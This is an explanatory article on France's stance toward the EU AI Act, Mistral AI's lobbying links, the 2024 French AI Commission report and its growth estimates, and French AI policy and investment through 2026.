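# Emmanuel Macron and France's 2024 AI Commission report: regulating AI or building it in Europe

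## Macron's objection to the EU AI Act, 2023 to early 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on it on 8 December 2023. Three days later Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, said in Toulouse that Europe risked regulating technology it no longer made. In March 2024 the AI Commission, an expert body the French government had set up the previous September, published a plan for France to make more of that technology itself. Its position overlapped with Macron's, but he objected to part of the law, while the AI Commission accepted it and asked for investment.

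### The law and the models that did not fit it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 and modelled it on product-safety law, so duties depend mainly on what a system is used for. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, remain legal, but the supplier must document the data, manage the risks, allow for human oversight and show that the system complies before selling it. In a 2023 statement, the Commission compared this check on software that reads X-rays to the approval of a car model before it goes on the road. Suppliers of chatbots and image generators have lighter transparency duties. The Act adds no duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

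General-purpose AI models, also called foundation models, are hard to fit into this scheme. Developers train them on broad data, and customers then adapt them to many tasks. The same model can write cover letters or rank job applicants, so nobody can assign it to a risk class in advance. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament decided that the developers of these models should have duties of their own, and included them in its negotiating position of June 2023. The argument for these duties is that a small firm building a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it. If all the duties fell on that firm, the developer would have none, even though only the developer can fix a defect in the model. The argument against them is that a model can cause harm only once someone uses it.

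By the autumn, the negotiators had reached a compromise that would impose strict controls on data and risk only on the most powerful models. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* described how the compromise quickly collapsed after these three large member states turned against it.

### Mistral AI and Cédric O

Mistral AI was the French company with the most at stake. Three researchers, two from Meta and one from Google DeepMind, founded it in spring 2023. Its public affairs director told a hearing that the founders had seen a need for models with a European cultural outlook (Ville de Paris, 2025). Mistral built language models and released several openly. At the end of December 2023, it was worth €2 billion (Institut Choiseul, 2024). That made it the obvious candidate for an AI champion, a home-grown company able to compete with the world's leading developers.

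Mistral also had political connections through Cédric O, who was a founding member of Macron's party, En Marche, according to his PRAIRIE Institute biography. O ran digital policy as a secretary of state until May 2022. Eleven months later he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the AI Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that France's transparency authority for public officials had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies.

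In the French Senate on 20 December 2023, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O of weakening the French position on the AI Act while holding a stake in Mistral, which stood to gain. She said he had never declared Mistral to the transparency authority and spoke of a possible conflict of interest. Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, answered that policing such conflicts was the authority's job and that the government had listened to everyone and followed the general interest. The record of the exchange (Sénat, 2023) does not settle whether O weakened the French position, because Morin-Desailly did not show what he had changed and Barrot did not say what contact he had had with the government.

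Critics also accused O of changing sides. In 2022, while still in office, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", which Corporate Europe Observatory contrasted with his later campaign. Testifying under oath in May 2026, O denied that his views had changed and said the provisions he opposed had entered the text only in September 2023. His denial is partly persuasive. The quoted 2022 remark was about regulation in general and did not mention general-purpose models, and at the 2026 hearing he asked for tougher rules on AI products for children, the kind of product his new company sells. But his date is wrong, because Parliament had adopted duties for model developers in June 2023.

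### June to December 2023

Macron initially focused on investment. In *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, Vanham and Gordon (2023) contrasted American executives asking Washington for rules with a French president who wanted to "invest like crazy". That same month, at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, Mensch asked Macron the first question on stage and got a sixteen-minute answer about AI strategy (French Tech Journal, *In The Spotlight*, 2023). When asked at the fair whether the draft Act was too rigid, Macron replied that the priority was to accelerate, but he did not yet object to any particular clause.

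The objection became specific over a few days in November 2023. On the 16th the programmer Simon Willison posted a statement by Mensch, who argued that legislators "cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". The law bans malware, Mensch reasoned, but does not regulate the programming language C just because someone might write malware in it (Willison, 2023). On the 17th Macron told a start-up event in Paris by video that regulation must be "controlled, not punitive" and that the Act should cover uses rather than technologies (Manila Bulletin, *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation*, 2023). By the 19th Reuters had seen a joint paper from France, Germany and Italy making the same case.

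Mistral probably supplied the wording of Macron's argument and some of its urgency, but nobody has shown whether he would have taken a different position without the company. He had been calling for speed since June, and in Germany the start-up Aleph Alpha was pressing its own government to regulate applications and leave models alone. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, gave the impression that founders could dictate policy. After a dinner with Macron at the Élysée, Polu wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next.

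The joint text, Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), was a "non-paper", an informal document that governments circulate during negotiations. It welcomed a comprehensive AI law. Its quarrel was with rules for foundation models, where the three governments rejected "un-tested norms" and proposed what they called "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The phrase sounds like a contradiction, but the mechanism behind it was fairly definite:

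- Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short technical description giving for example the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the intended use, known limits, studies of bias and the results of security testing.
- A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and the authority would make suspected violations public.
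- No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breach, governments could design penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment.
- All foundation models would follow the same rules, with no stricter tier for the most powerful.

The last point undid the autumn compromise. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* called the paper a U-turn, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) later judged that France had "almost sunk" the whole Act. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported on 29 November that Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, had replied that setting innovation against regulation was a false dichotomy.

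The agreement of 8 December, reached after some 36 hours of talks, gave each side part of what it wanted. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and pass information to the companies that build on it, a binding and more demanding version of the model card. The agreement kept codes of practice as a way to show compliance, and it kept the stricter tier. Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must also test it for serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Developers in both groups can be fined for breaking the rules.

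Judgements of who won differ. Corporate Europe Observatory called the three-country front largely successful, because most of Parliament's binding obligations had gone, including fundamental-rights checks, and by its count only OpenAI's GPT-4 then crossed the threshold. GZERO Media wrote in *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* that France had tried "unsuccessfully" to water the law down. The two verdicts use different baselines. France gained a good deal compared with Parliament's June text but lost on tiers and sanctions compared with its own November paper. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

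### What Macron said in Toulouse

Macron complained about the Act on 11 December while explaining how he meant to fund domestic technology. He was adding new priorities to France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan launched in October 2021. By the time of the announcement, the government had committed almost half of the money to more than 3,200 projects. The news report *France 2030* (2023) listed natural hydrogen, space cargo and electronic components for AI among the new priorities.

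Macron objected to Europe regulating AI faster and more strictly than its rivals. Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder* quotes him as saying that Europe can choose to regulate "much faster and much more strongly than our main competitors", but that it will then be regulating things it no longer produces or invents, which is never a good idea. He was also worried that Europe would have the world's toughest regime for foundation models. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) presented him as rejecting the regulation of AI across the EU, but the longer quotation in Računalniške novice is the better guide to his position. It is also consistent with a paper his government had signed a month earlier, in which it welcomed an AI law.

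Macron argued that Europe regulates AI sooner and more strictly than its rivals, which raises costs for European developers, who are already behind. Production would then move elsewhere or never start, and European rules would govern products that others make.

Macron had some evidence for his comparison with Europe's rivals. He pointed to Britain, whose companies would face no such restrictions at home, and the United States had an executive order on AI but no comparable statute. China fits his argument less well. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une autorité française de l'IA* noted that Beijing had moved quickly to regulate AI strictly, including the companies that market general-purpose systems. China was one of the two countries that Macron described as far ahead of Europe, even though it had binding rules for this technology. The comparison is rough, since the Chinese rules focus heavily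 on controlling content, but it suggests that strict regulation and a strong industry can coexist.

Macron's claim about costs was an assertion, for which reporters recorded no figure from him, and better evidence was still missing years later. When the rapporteur of the 2026 inquiry told Cédric O that nobody had been able to give her a macroeconomic study of what such regulation costs companies, he said he had none either. He could not recall which articles of the AI Act caused trouble. He also said that companies above the computing threshold must seek an authorisation, but the Act requires them to notify the European Commission. He argued more carefully that a company as well funded as Mistral can absorb the paperwork, while a new one may not be able to. That is plausible for the basic documentation duties but less so for the strict tier, because a company that could afford to train a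 model above the threshold in 2023 was not small, though O expects such training to become easier.

Macron also did not show that production was leaving Europe. He said Europe would have to revisit the rules "if we lose leaders or pioneers because of that." That was a reasonable promise, but the loss was a forecast. Europe's lag behind the United States and China also predates the Act, so it cannot be evidence of the Act's effects. In 2026, Cédric O named funding as the main problem, saying that a good European start-up can raise €10 million to €30 million fairly easily but then finds very little European capital for growth. If he is right, regulation is at most a secondary reason for the gap.

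### Vestager and Breton

The Act does impose European rules on foreign products, the last step in Macron's argument, because it applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had championed the law, regarded this as its strength. When some technology executives threatened to leave over the draft, he answered that no company would do so, "as the EU market is the biggest digital market", as quoted in Kramer Levin's *France's take on artificial intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. He was soon proved right about OpenAI, whose head, Sam Altman, threatened to leave Europe because of the Act and then had to back down, according to The Conference Board's *Regulating AI without hindering open source boom*.

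Breton's point weakens the argument about costs more than he gets credit for. If American companies must meet the same duties to sell in Europe, the Act gives them no advantage there. European developers are at a disadvantage only where they are smaller, because fixed costs weigh more heavily on them, or where they compete abroad against firms that do not sell in Europe. Breton did not answer Macron's larger worry that foreign companies could comply fully while Europe still produced no AI of its own.

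Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, answered Macron by arguing that the Act would help innovation because it gave companies legal certainty. A firm building on somebody else's model would know what it could expect from the developer. France accepted the principle, and the three-country paper had called legal certainty "of utmost importance". But a law provides certainty only if people can tell what it requires. O complained in 2026 that unclear rules hurt entrepreneurs more than strict ones do, and that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law conflict in places, though he could give no example. If he is right, his complaint is an argument for a clearer law, not necessarily a weaker one.

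### The vote and the Microsoft deal

France dropped its resistance on 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million and let Mistral train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers.

Critics thought the deal showed that the talk of a European champion was hollow. France had fought for lighter rules so that a home-grown company could compete with the American giants, and that company had now signed with one of them. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that participants in the negotiations had noticed the large American companies easing off their lobbying, and he asked whether the deal was already being prepared at that time. Green members of the European Parliament asked Breton and Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, and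 the European Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law. The timing justifies the question, but Corporate Europe Observatory, which set out these suspicions at length, produced no document showing that Microsoft had directed Mistral's lobbying.

The government defended the deal. In early March Marina Ferrari, who had taken over the digital portfolio, told the National Assembly that France should be glad such a young company could strike an agreement with Microsoft. She said Mistral had always mixed open and commercial models, and that its plan to sell through many channels would reduce market concentration (Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* records the exchange). She had a fair case on ownership, since €15 million was less than 1% of Mistral's value in December, but Mistral depended on the computing power and access to customers that Microsoft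 could provide. Two years later the inquiry's rapporteur still put non-European suppliers' share of cloud services at 80%.

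## March 2024: why the report says France must build AI

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission gave Macron its report, *AI* (2024), on 13 March, about two weeks after Mistral announced its deal with Microsoft. The report said that France relied too heavily on a few American suppliers. Macron had worried in Toulouse about regulating technology that Europe did not make, but the commission's concern was that Europe did not make it, whatever the rules.

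### Who wrote it

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up the commission on 19 September 2023 and gave it six months to propose changes to the national AI strategy. The French Ministry of Culture (2023) listed the tasks ahead as training, investment and suitable regulation to guard against abuses.

Philippe Aghion, an economist of innovation at the Collège de France, and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, led the commission's thirteen other members. These included Mistral's Arthur Mensch and Cédric O, as well as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind. Employees of American companies therefore helped write a report about dependence on those companies. Franca Salis-Madinier came from the CFDT trade union and Martin Tisné from philanthropy. All the members served in a personal capacity.

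The commission's members met every Friday, heard some 600 experts and interested parties, and took contributions from 7,000 people through Agora, the government's consultation app. The members gave the text their "general approval", and it represents a majority consensus, so any one sentence may not reflect the views of Mensch or the trade unionist. Mistral stood to gain from a central recommendation, more capital for French AI companies, so the report's figures are worth checking. Many of them come from the OECD and other public sources.

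### How far behind, and why

In 2022, venture capital, which funds young, risky companies, put $56.8 billion into AI in the United States and $2.8 billion in France, a gap of about 20 times. The AI Commission put the gap at three to four times after adjusting for the size of each economy. Aghion told members of parliament that France invested a third as much as the United States as a share of GDP, according to OPECST's record of the hearing, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024).

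This second figure depends heavily on how the two countries' sizes are measured. At market exchange rates, the American economy was about nine times the size of the French one in 2022, so relative to GDP the United States invested only a little over twice as much as France. Adjusting GDP for price levels raises the ratio to about three, and comparing investment per head raises it to about four. France is behind on every measure, but the AI Commission's call to "at least triple" investment is based on the ones that show larger gaps.

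The rest of the diagnosis covers most of the industry:

- Nvidia, an American company, held 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models.
- Three American companies held two-thirds of the world market for data centres.
- A ranking of the 30 most accurate foundation models included only three European developers, two French and one German.
- Ten of the 100 largest technology companies were European at the end of 2023. Europe also lacked companies of the second rank, such as Adobe, Uber or Stripe.

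The AI Commission blamed aversion to risk, bureaucracy (especially in public research) and too little public engagement with the technology. It also found that funding was too weak to produce world-class companies. European funds rarely invested more than €30 million at a time, while some AI companies needed hundreds of millions.

The AI Act is not among these causes, and the AI Commission's figures confirm that the gap is older than the law. Between 2013 and 2022, 2.5 times as many AI companies found funding in the United States as in Europe, and the venture capital figures also end in 2022. Investors may have anticipated the Act from the 2021 draft, but French venture capital for AI more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2022.

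On older rules, however, the AI Commission wanted to abolish some of the prior authorisations that researchers need for health data, and to get faster answers from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. It also cited a survey in which 51% of European generative AI start-ups named financing as a main challenge and 24% named regulation, the second most common answer. But when the members looked back over twenty years of digital policy, they complained that regulation had come too late, which was nearly the opposite of Macron's complaint. When a deputy asked at the hearing whether the AI Act would hold France back, Bouverot replied that the Act was now adopted and that the task was to apply it as simply as possible.

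### Why not use other people's AI

The AI Commission argued that France must build AI because AI models, unlike arithmetic, are not neutral. It contrasted them with multiplication tables, which the Babylonians used first and which nobody in France wants to replace with a French version.

A model picks up cultural references from its training data, and 93% of the data used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 was in English. The commission's example was that ChatGPT credits the first aeroplane flight to the Wright brothers, while a French person would name Clément Ader. This is a poor example because most historians also credit the Wrights. Ader's machine barely left the ground in 1890, and he could not steer it. A question on which French and American values differ, such as religious dress in schools, would have made the point better. More French training data would also improve anybody's model, so building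 one in France is not the only remedy.

The argument about dependence is better. An army or an energy company needs to know how a model was trained and where it fails before relying on it, and a foreign supplier may not tell them. Relations with the supplier's government may also worsen. The AI Commission pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required American cloud companies to notify the US government when foreign customers trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The Commission saw this requirement as a risk to business secrets and an obstacle to foreign developers. Mistral's deal with Microsoft is a concrete example of the dependence that worried the Commission, and it shows that a French model solves little on its own if it still runs on American machines.

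France ran a digital trade deficit of at least €22 billion in 2019, almost as large as its whole trade deficit of €23 billion. The comparison overstates the problem, because a country can sensibly buy software and sell aircraft. France should worry more that the profits and skilled jobs from AI may go abroad, as they did with earlier digital technology.

Still, the AI Commission did not recommend self-sufficiency. It thought that controlling every good and service behind AI was technically and financially impossible, and it doubted that Europe could fully master the technology even in the medium term. It wanted France to use good tools at once, wherever they came from, and buy more from Europe as European expertise grew. The members called this "interdependence". A country that supplies something others need can bargain with them, as the Netherlands can because a Dutch company leads the world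 in machines for making chips.

For a similar reason, the members warned against endless catch-up. They wanted France to win in a few links of the value chain, the series of businesses that runs from chips through models to finished software. They suggested specialising in AI that uses less energy, but they were vague about which links to choose and also asked for action on chips, computing power, data and talent, which make up a large part of the chain. They conceded that the state is bad at predicting the next successful innovation, which is a good reason not to chase the leaders but also makes it difficult to pick the right links.

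### The growth estimate

The AI Commission expected AI to raise French GDP by €250 billion to €420 billion after ten years. It based this estimate on a comparison with electricity and digital technology, and Aghion and Bunel (2024) later published the underlying numbers in *AI and Growth*. In Europe, labour productivity (output for a given amount of work) grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% a year between 1921 and 1932, as electricity spread through industry, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. In the United States, productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year to 2.2% after 1995 as digital technology spread, a gain of 0.8 points. The AI Commission assumed that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth from 2024.

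The conversion into euros is easy to check. Official forecasts had the French economy growing by 1.35% a year in the medium term. If a GDP of about €2.8 trillion grows by 2.15% or 2.65% a year instead, after ten years it is €260 billion to €435 billion larger than at the forecast rate, close to the published range. The AI Commission also wrote that AI could double France's annual growth, but this is true only at the top of the range; at the bottom, growth rises by about 60%. Other passages refer back to a gain of 1.5 points a year and to €500 billion. Neither figure matches the calculation, so some may be left over from earlier drafts.

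This gain comes from automating tasks and is temporary. Once every company has adopted AI, growth returns to its old rate, though output remains higher than it would have been. AI might also speed up research, which could raise the growth rate permanently. The AI Commission mentioned AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, and another system that had proposed 2.2 million new materials, though researchers still have to make and test them. The commission did not estimate the size of this second effect.

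The method is weak because it uses no evidence about AI. Aghion and Bunel measured the gains from electricity and computers and assumed that AI would bring as much. They also attributed all of the acceleration of the 1920s to electricity. They left out 1914 to 1920 to remove the effects of war and rebuilding, but rebuilding in France went on well after 1920. The 0.8 points were also an American gain, and by the AI Commission's own account, France benefited little from digital technology.

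### The dispute with Acemoglu

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated the gain from AI by looking at tasks rather than history. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated in 2024, multiplies the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average saving on that activity. Aghion and Simon Bunel, who had been a rapporteur for the AI Commission, responded in June 2024. They split the same formula into four terms and got a result ten times higher.

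| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Because the terms are multiplied together, three moderate disagreements produce a tenfold gap. The largest disagreement is over exposure, where the estimates differ by a factor of three and Acemoglu's is better supported. His figure comes from a study of whether a language model could substantially cut the time a task takes. The 60% comes from a study of the human abilities that work requires, and it is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. AI can have many of the abilities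 a job requires without saving 40% of the labour in it, so multiplying 60% by 40% probably overstates the gain.

Aghion and Bunel are right about cost. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision at current prices, and keeping it fixed for ten years means assuming that AI will get no cheaper. They cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which would make AI worthwhile for about half of the exposed tasks within a decade.

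The dispute over savings is narrower. Acemoglu averaged two experiments, one with customer service staff and one with professional writing tasks. He excluded a third, in which programmers gained 56%, because he considered its task too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel included it. For customer service staff, they also used the 25% gain reached after a few months, while Acemoglu used the 14% gain from the first month. All three experiments tested tools from 2023 or earlier, so even the higher average may be too low for later systems.

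Combining Acemoglu's exposure figure with the other two figures from Aghion and Bunel gives about 0.23 percentage points a year. For France, that would be roughly €70 billion after ten years, compared with about €20 billion using Acemoglu's numbers alone. Aghion and Bunel's full range is wider, from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

They described their 0.68 as of the same order as the AI Commission's estimate. It is below the bottom of the Commission's range, but the task formula gives total factor productivity, which leaves out the effect of any extra equipment that companies buy. The Commission's estimate is for labour productivity, which includes that effect and usually rises more.

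Later estimates mostly fall between the two camps. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework sector by sector, with slow, medium and fast adoption, and projected labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the G7 countries most exposed to AI. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, a review of this and related work, gives 0.3 to 0.7 points of total factor productivity for the United States and up to 50% less for the other G7 countries. This suggests France could gain 0.15 to 0.7 points, two to ten times Acemoglu's figure.

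Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave a higher estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). The estimate is based on data on how people use Claude and may be too high, because Anthropic sells Claude and people presumably use it most where it works best. The AI Commission's range therefore looks high for France but not absurd.

### Making AI or adopting it

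The gain of €250 billion to €420 billion depends only on French companies using AI, not on France making it. A French insurer that uses an American model to handle claims faster becomes more productive, and most of the benefit stays in France unless the supplier charges enough to capture it. The OECD projections likewise depend on how exposed a country's industries are to AI and how quickly they adopt it.

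The AI Commission partly conceded this. It wrote that France would get much of the value from deploying AI quickly and could not wait for European tools. Yet it also claimed that the main benefits would go only to countries that master the technology, and its evidence for that is thin. It noted that the industries that produce or heavily use digital technology explain almost all of the productivity gap that opened between France and the United States from 1997 to 2006, but this groups producers with users. Its other example was China, which closed itself to foreign trade and technology from the 17th century and by 1900 had a tenth of British income per head. But China refused to adopt new technology, which nobody proposes that France do with AI.

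If France wanted only growth, it would do better to speed up AI adoption, where the AI Commission found it behind the United States, Britain and Scandinavia. The economic case for producing AI rests more on competition. Aghion has argued that the American technology giants raised growth between 1995 and 2005, then depressed it by becoming dominant enough to discourage new companies. In AI they have been dominant from the start, and could charge their customers high prices. A competitor from any country, including Canada or Korea, would help keep prices down, so France needs a European supplier in particular only if it fears that non-European ones will cut it off or use its dependence against it.

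## What France and the EU did next, March 2024 to December 2026

The AI Commission asked for about €5 billion of public money a year for five years. The French state has provided much less. French leaders have announced far larger sums since 2024, but most of that money is investment promised by private companies, many of them foreign.

### Public money

France already had a national AI strategy when the AI Commission reported. Its first phase, from 2018 to 2022, mainly supported research. The government announced a second phase in November 2021 to spread AI through the economy, then had to rework the plan because it had not foreseen the boom that followed ChatGPT. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, traces what happened to the strategy's funding.

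| State money for the second phase | Amount | Share of the original promise |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in November 2021 | €1,500 million | 100% |
| Finally budgeted | €1,055 million | 70% |
| Committed by 30 June 2025 | €830 million | 55% |
| Paid by 30 June 2025 | €289 million | 19% |

The state had paid out only 27% of the final budget. The auditor's headline figure is 35% because it measures payments as a share of commitments. Most programmes started one to three years late. The largest, which funds nine university centres called IA Clusters, made its first commitments at the end of 2024, three years after it was announced. By then its budget had fallen from €450 million to €360 million.

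The government had designed the second phase earlier, so it was not a response to the AI Commission. The third phase, launched in February 2025, is a fairer test of the Commission's influence. The auditor gave amounts for five of the third phase's measures, totalling €335 million. Of this, €170 million was already in the state's cloud computing strategy, and €40 million for research chairs was delayed spending from the second phase. The remaining €125 million was new money, with €100 million for ambitious industrial projects and €25 million for chips and related software.

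The government announced another €655 million in June 2026, according to *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question from the deputy Antoine Valentin to the digital minister. Together, these new sums come to about a sixth of what the AI Commission wanted in a single year.

By a broader count, which includes projects in electronics, cloud computing and other fields, the state had committed €3.4 billion to AI across France 2030 by the end of 2024. That averages a little over €1 billion a year over the plan's first three years, still about a fifth of the AI Commission's figure.

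### Which recommendations survived

The government acted on several of the AI Commission's priorities. In *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle announced a national institute to evaluate AI and its safety. It also reported a fourfold increase in public computing power and set a target of training 100,000 people a year in AI, up from 40,000. France 2030 is funding a project by Mistral, the national library and the national audiovisual archive to put more French material into Mistral's models. The project directly addresses the AI Commission's complaint about training data and costs little compared with building data centres.

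The government did least to help companies adopt AI, although this was the official aim of the second phase. Adoption got €10 million, 1% of the budget, while research and higher education got 65%. This is the auditor's most damaging finding, because the AI Commission's growth estimate depended on companies using AI. In July 2025, when only 13% of small and medium-sized firms had adopted AI, the government launched a plan called Osez l'IA ("Dare AI"). The target is for 80% of these firms to use AI by 2030, and the plan offers 300 advisers, training and a 40% subsidy for consultants who look for ways a firm could use AI.

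The AI Commission also wanted the state to buy more European technology as that technology improved, but the auditor found that the state had hardly used its purchasing power. Its digital directorate preferred to build its own tools, including an assistant for staff at public service counters that gave poor answers and could not reliably trace its sources. In July 2026, Valentin complained that the government was promising all civil servants a "sovereign" assistant by the end of the year without saying whose servers it would run on.

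The AI Commission had also called for binding global standards for AI, and that call has made no progress. About sixty countries signed the declaration of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, which asked for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, as a deputy later told the Assemblée nationale. The declaration is not binding, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

The auditor did find successes. France had one company making generative AI models at the start of 2023 and about ten by 2025, and the number of its AI start-ups had doubled since 2021 to more than 1,000. France also rose from 13th to 5th in the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries. The auditor dated that rise to September 2025, but the government was already citing fifth place in February. France therefore rose before the state had paid out most of the money for the second phase, so that spending can explain little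 of the rise.

In its summary, the Cour des comptes judged France comparable to its competitors, apart from the United States and China, in most AI innovation. It wanted a secretariat under the prime minister to run AI policy in place of the national coordinator, who had almost no staff. The government called AI a national priority, but the coordinator had left in July 2025 and, according to Valentin, the post stayed empty until March 2026.

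### The €109 billion

Macron announced a much larger sum at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, when he told investors that French and foreign private companies had confirmed €109 billion of investment in France "for the years to come". *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the text of his speech, shows that he called it private money, so it is not comparable with the AI Commission's public budget.

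Macron said the sum matched recent American announcements after adjusting for market size. He probably meant Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan that OpenAI and its partners had announced three weeks earlier. The two sums are similar per head, since the United States has about five times as many people as France, but both were promised investments.

Most of the money was for data centres. The government had found 35 sites for them, but the grid operator could not connect any of them before 2027, so in December 2026 much of the €109 billion is probably still only planned. Macron's best selling point was electricity. France exported about 90 terawatt-hours in 2024, most of its power is nuclear, and he told investors they could just "plug". But the grid operator was already connecting data centres with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, and if they ran at full power all year, they would use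 about half as much electricity as France exported.

The pledges have kept growing. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to spend up to €75 billion on French data centres and that the annual Choose France investment summit had brought in €93 billion. The two figures probably overlap.

These investments give France computing power, which the AI Commission wanted, but not necessarily control over it. A joint venture between the French public investment bank Bpifrance, an Emirati fund and two AI companies is to build the largest site, with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. Microsoft made the largest AI pledge at the 2024 Choose France summit, €4 billion. A foreign government would find it harder to switch off a data centre near Paris than one in Virginia, but the Paris centre's owner, chips and models may all be American.

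### Simpler rules

Macron also called for simpler regulation at the summit, both in France and in Europe. "We are most of the time too slow", he said, and he wanted Europe to "synchronize with the rest of the world". He promised investors the approach France had used to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire: a fixed deadline, shorter procedures and one person in charge. His examples were permits, clinical trials and approvals to put products on the market, and he did not mention the AI Act. He also promised to keep protecting copyright and children.

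The government could change planning law itself. An earlier law on green industry had cut the best-case time for a permit from nine months to six. The February 2025 plan would let large data centres use a fast track for projects of national interest, exempt them from the national public debate procedure, and remove one level of appeal, which would save nine to eighteen months in court. These measures would address a delay that investors had complained about to Macron, but would also remove some of the ways residents can object.

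The main European result of the push for simplification was the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. In a speech, Macron had asked the EU to simplify its rules, but this does not show how much France influenced the text. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

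The Omnibus postponed the rules on risky uses but left in place the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Companies that build or sell high-risk software gained most, and Mistral still had to document its models. Macron had wanted different relief in 2023, when he objected to rules on models rather than on uses.

The amendment to the AI Act also banned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Macron's 2023 approach allows for such a ban because the ban targets a harmful use.

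The delay also makes his argument about costs harder to test. No company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so only firms that prepared early have borne direct compliance costs. Uncertainty about the duties may have put off some investors, but postponing them to two different dates, depending on the product, does not remove that uncertainty.

### Mistral in 2026

Investors valued Mistral at €2 billion at the end of 2023, €6 billion by early 2025 and $24 billion (about €22 billion) in November 2026. The last figure comes from AFP, the French news agency, in eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026). AFP also reported that the French state holds an indirect stake in the company and that Mistral's technology lags behind that of its American and Chinese competitors.

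Mistral does not lead among open models either. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that on 3 December a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked first among open models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Mistral is not yet a champion outside Europe. Its valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn, and it could earn a good deal from customers who want a European supplier even if its models are not the best.

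Valentin complained that Mistral's main investors were not European. That is incomplete at best, because the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, announced a €1.3 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025. His argument about funding was stronger. Citing Stanford University's AI Index, he put private AI investment in the United States at $286 billion in 2025. French AI start-ups had raised about €2 billion the year before. Even if that had tripled in 2025, as the AI Commission wanted, US investment would have been more than 40 times as large, compared with 20 times in 2022.

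### The June 2026 access cut

In June 2026 the US government cut off all foreign countries from the most powerful models made by Anthropic, a leading American AI company. According to AFP, the cutoff lasted two weeks and caused alarm in Europe about dependence on the United States.

The AI Commission had warned in 2024 that a supplier's government might turn hostile, and the June cutoff strengthened the security case for a European supplier. A French company that had built its software on Anthropic's best models lost access to them because of a decision in Washington that it could do nothing about.

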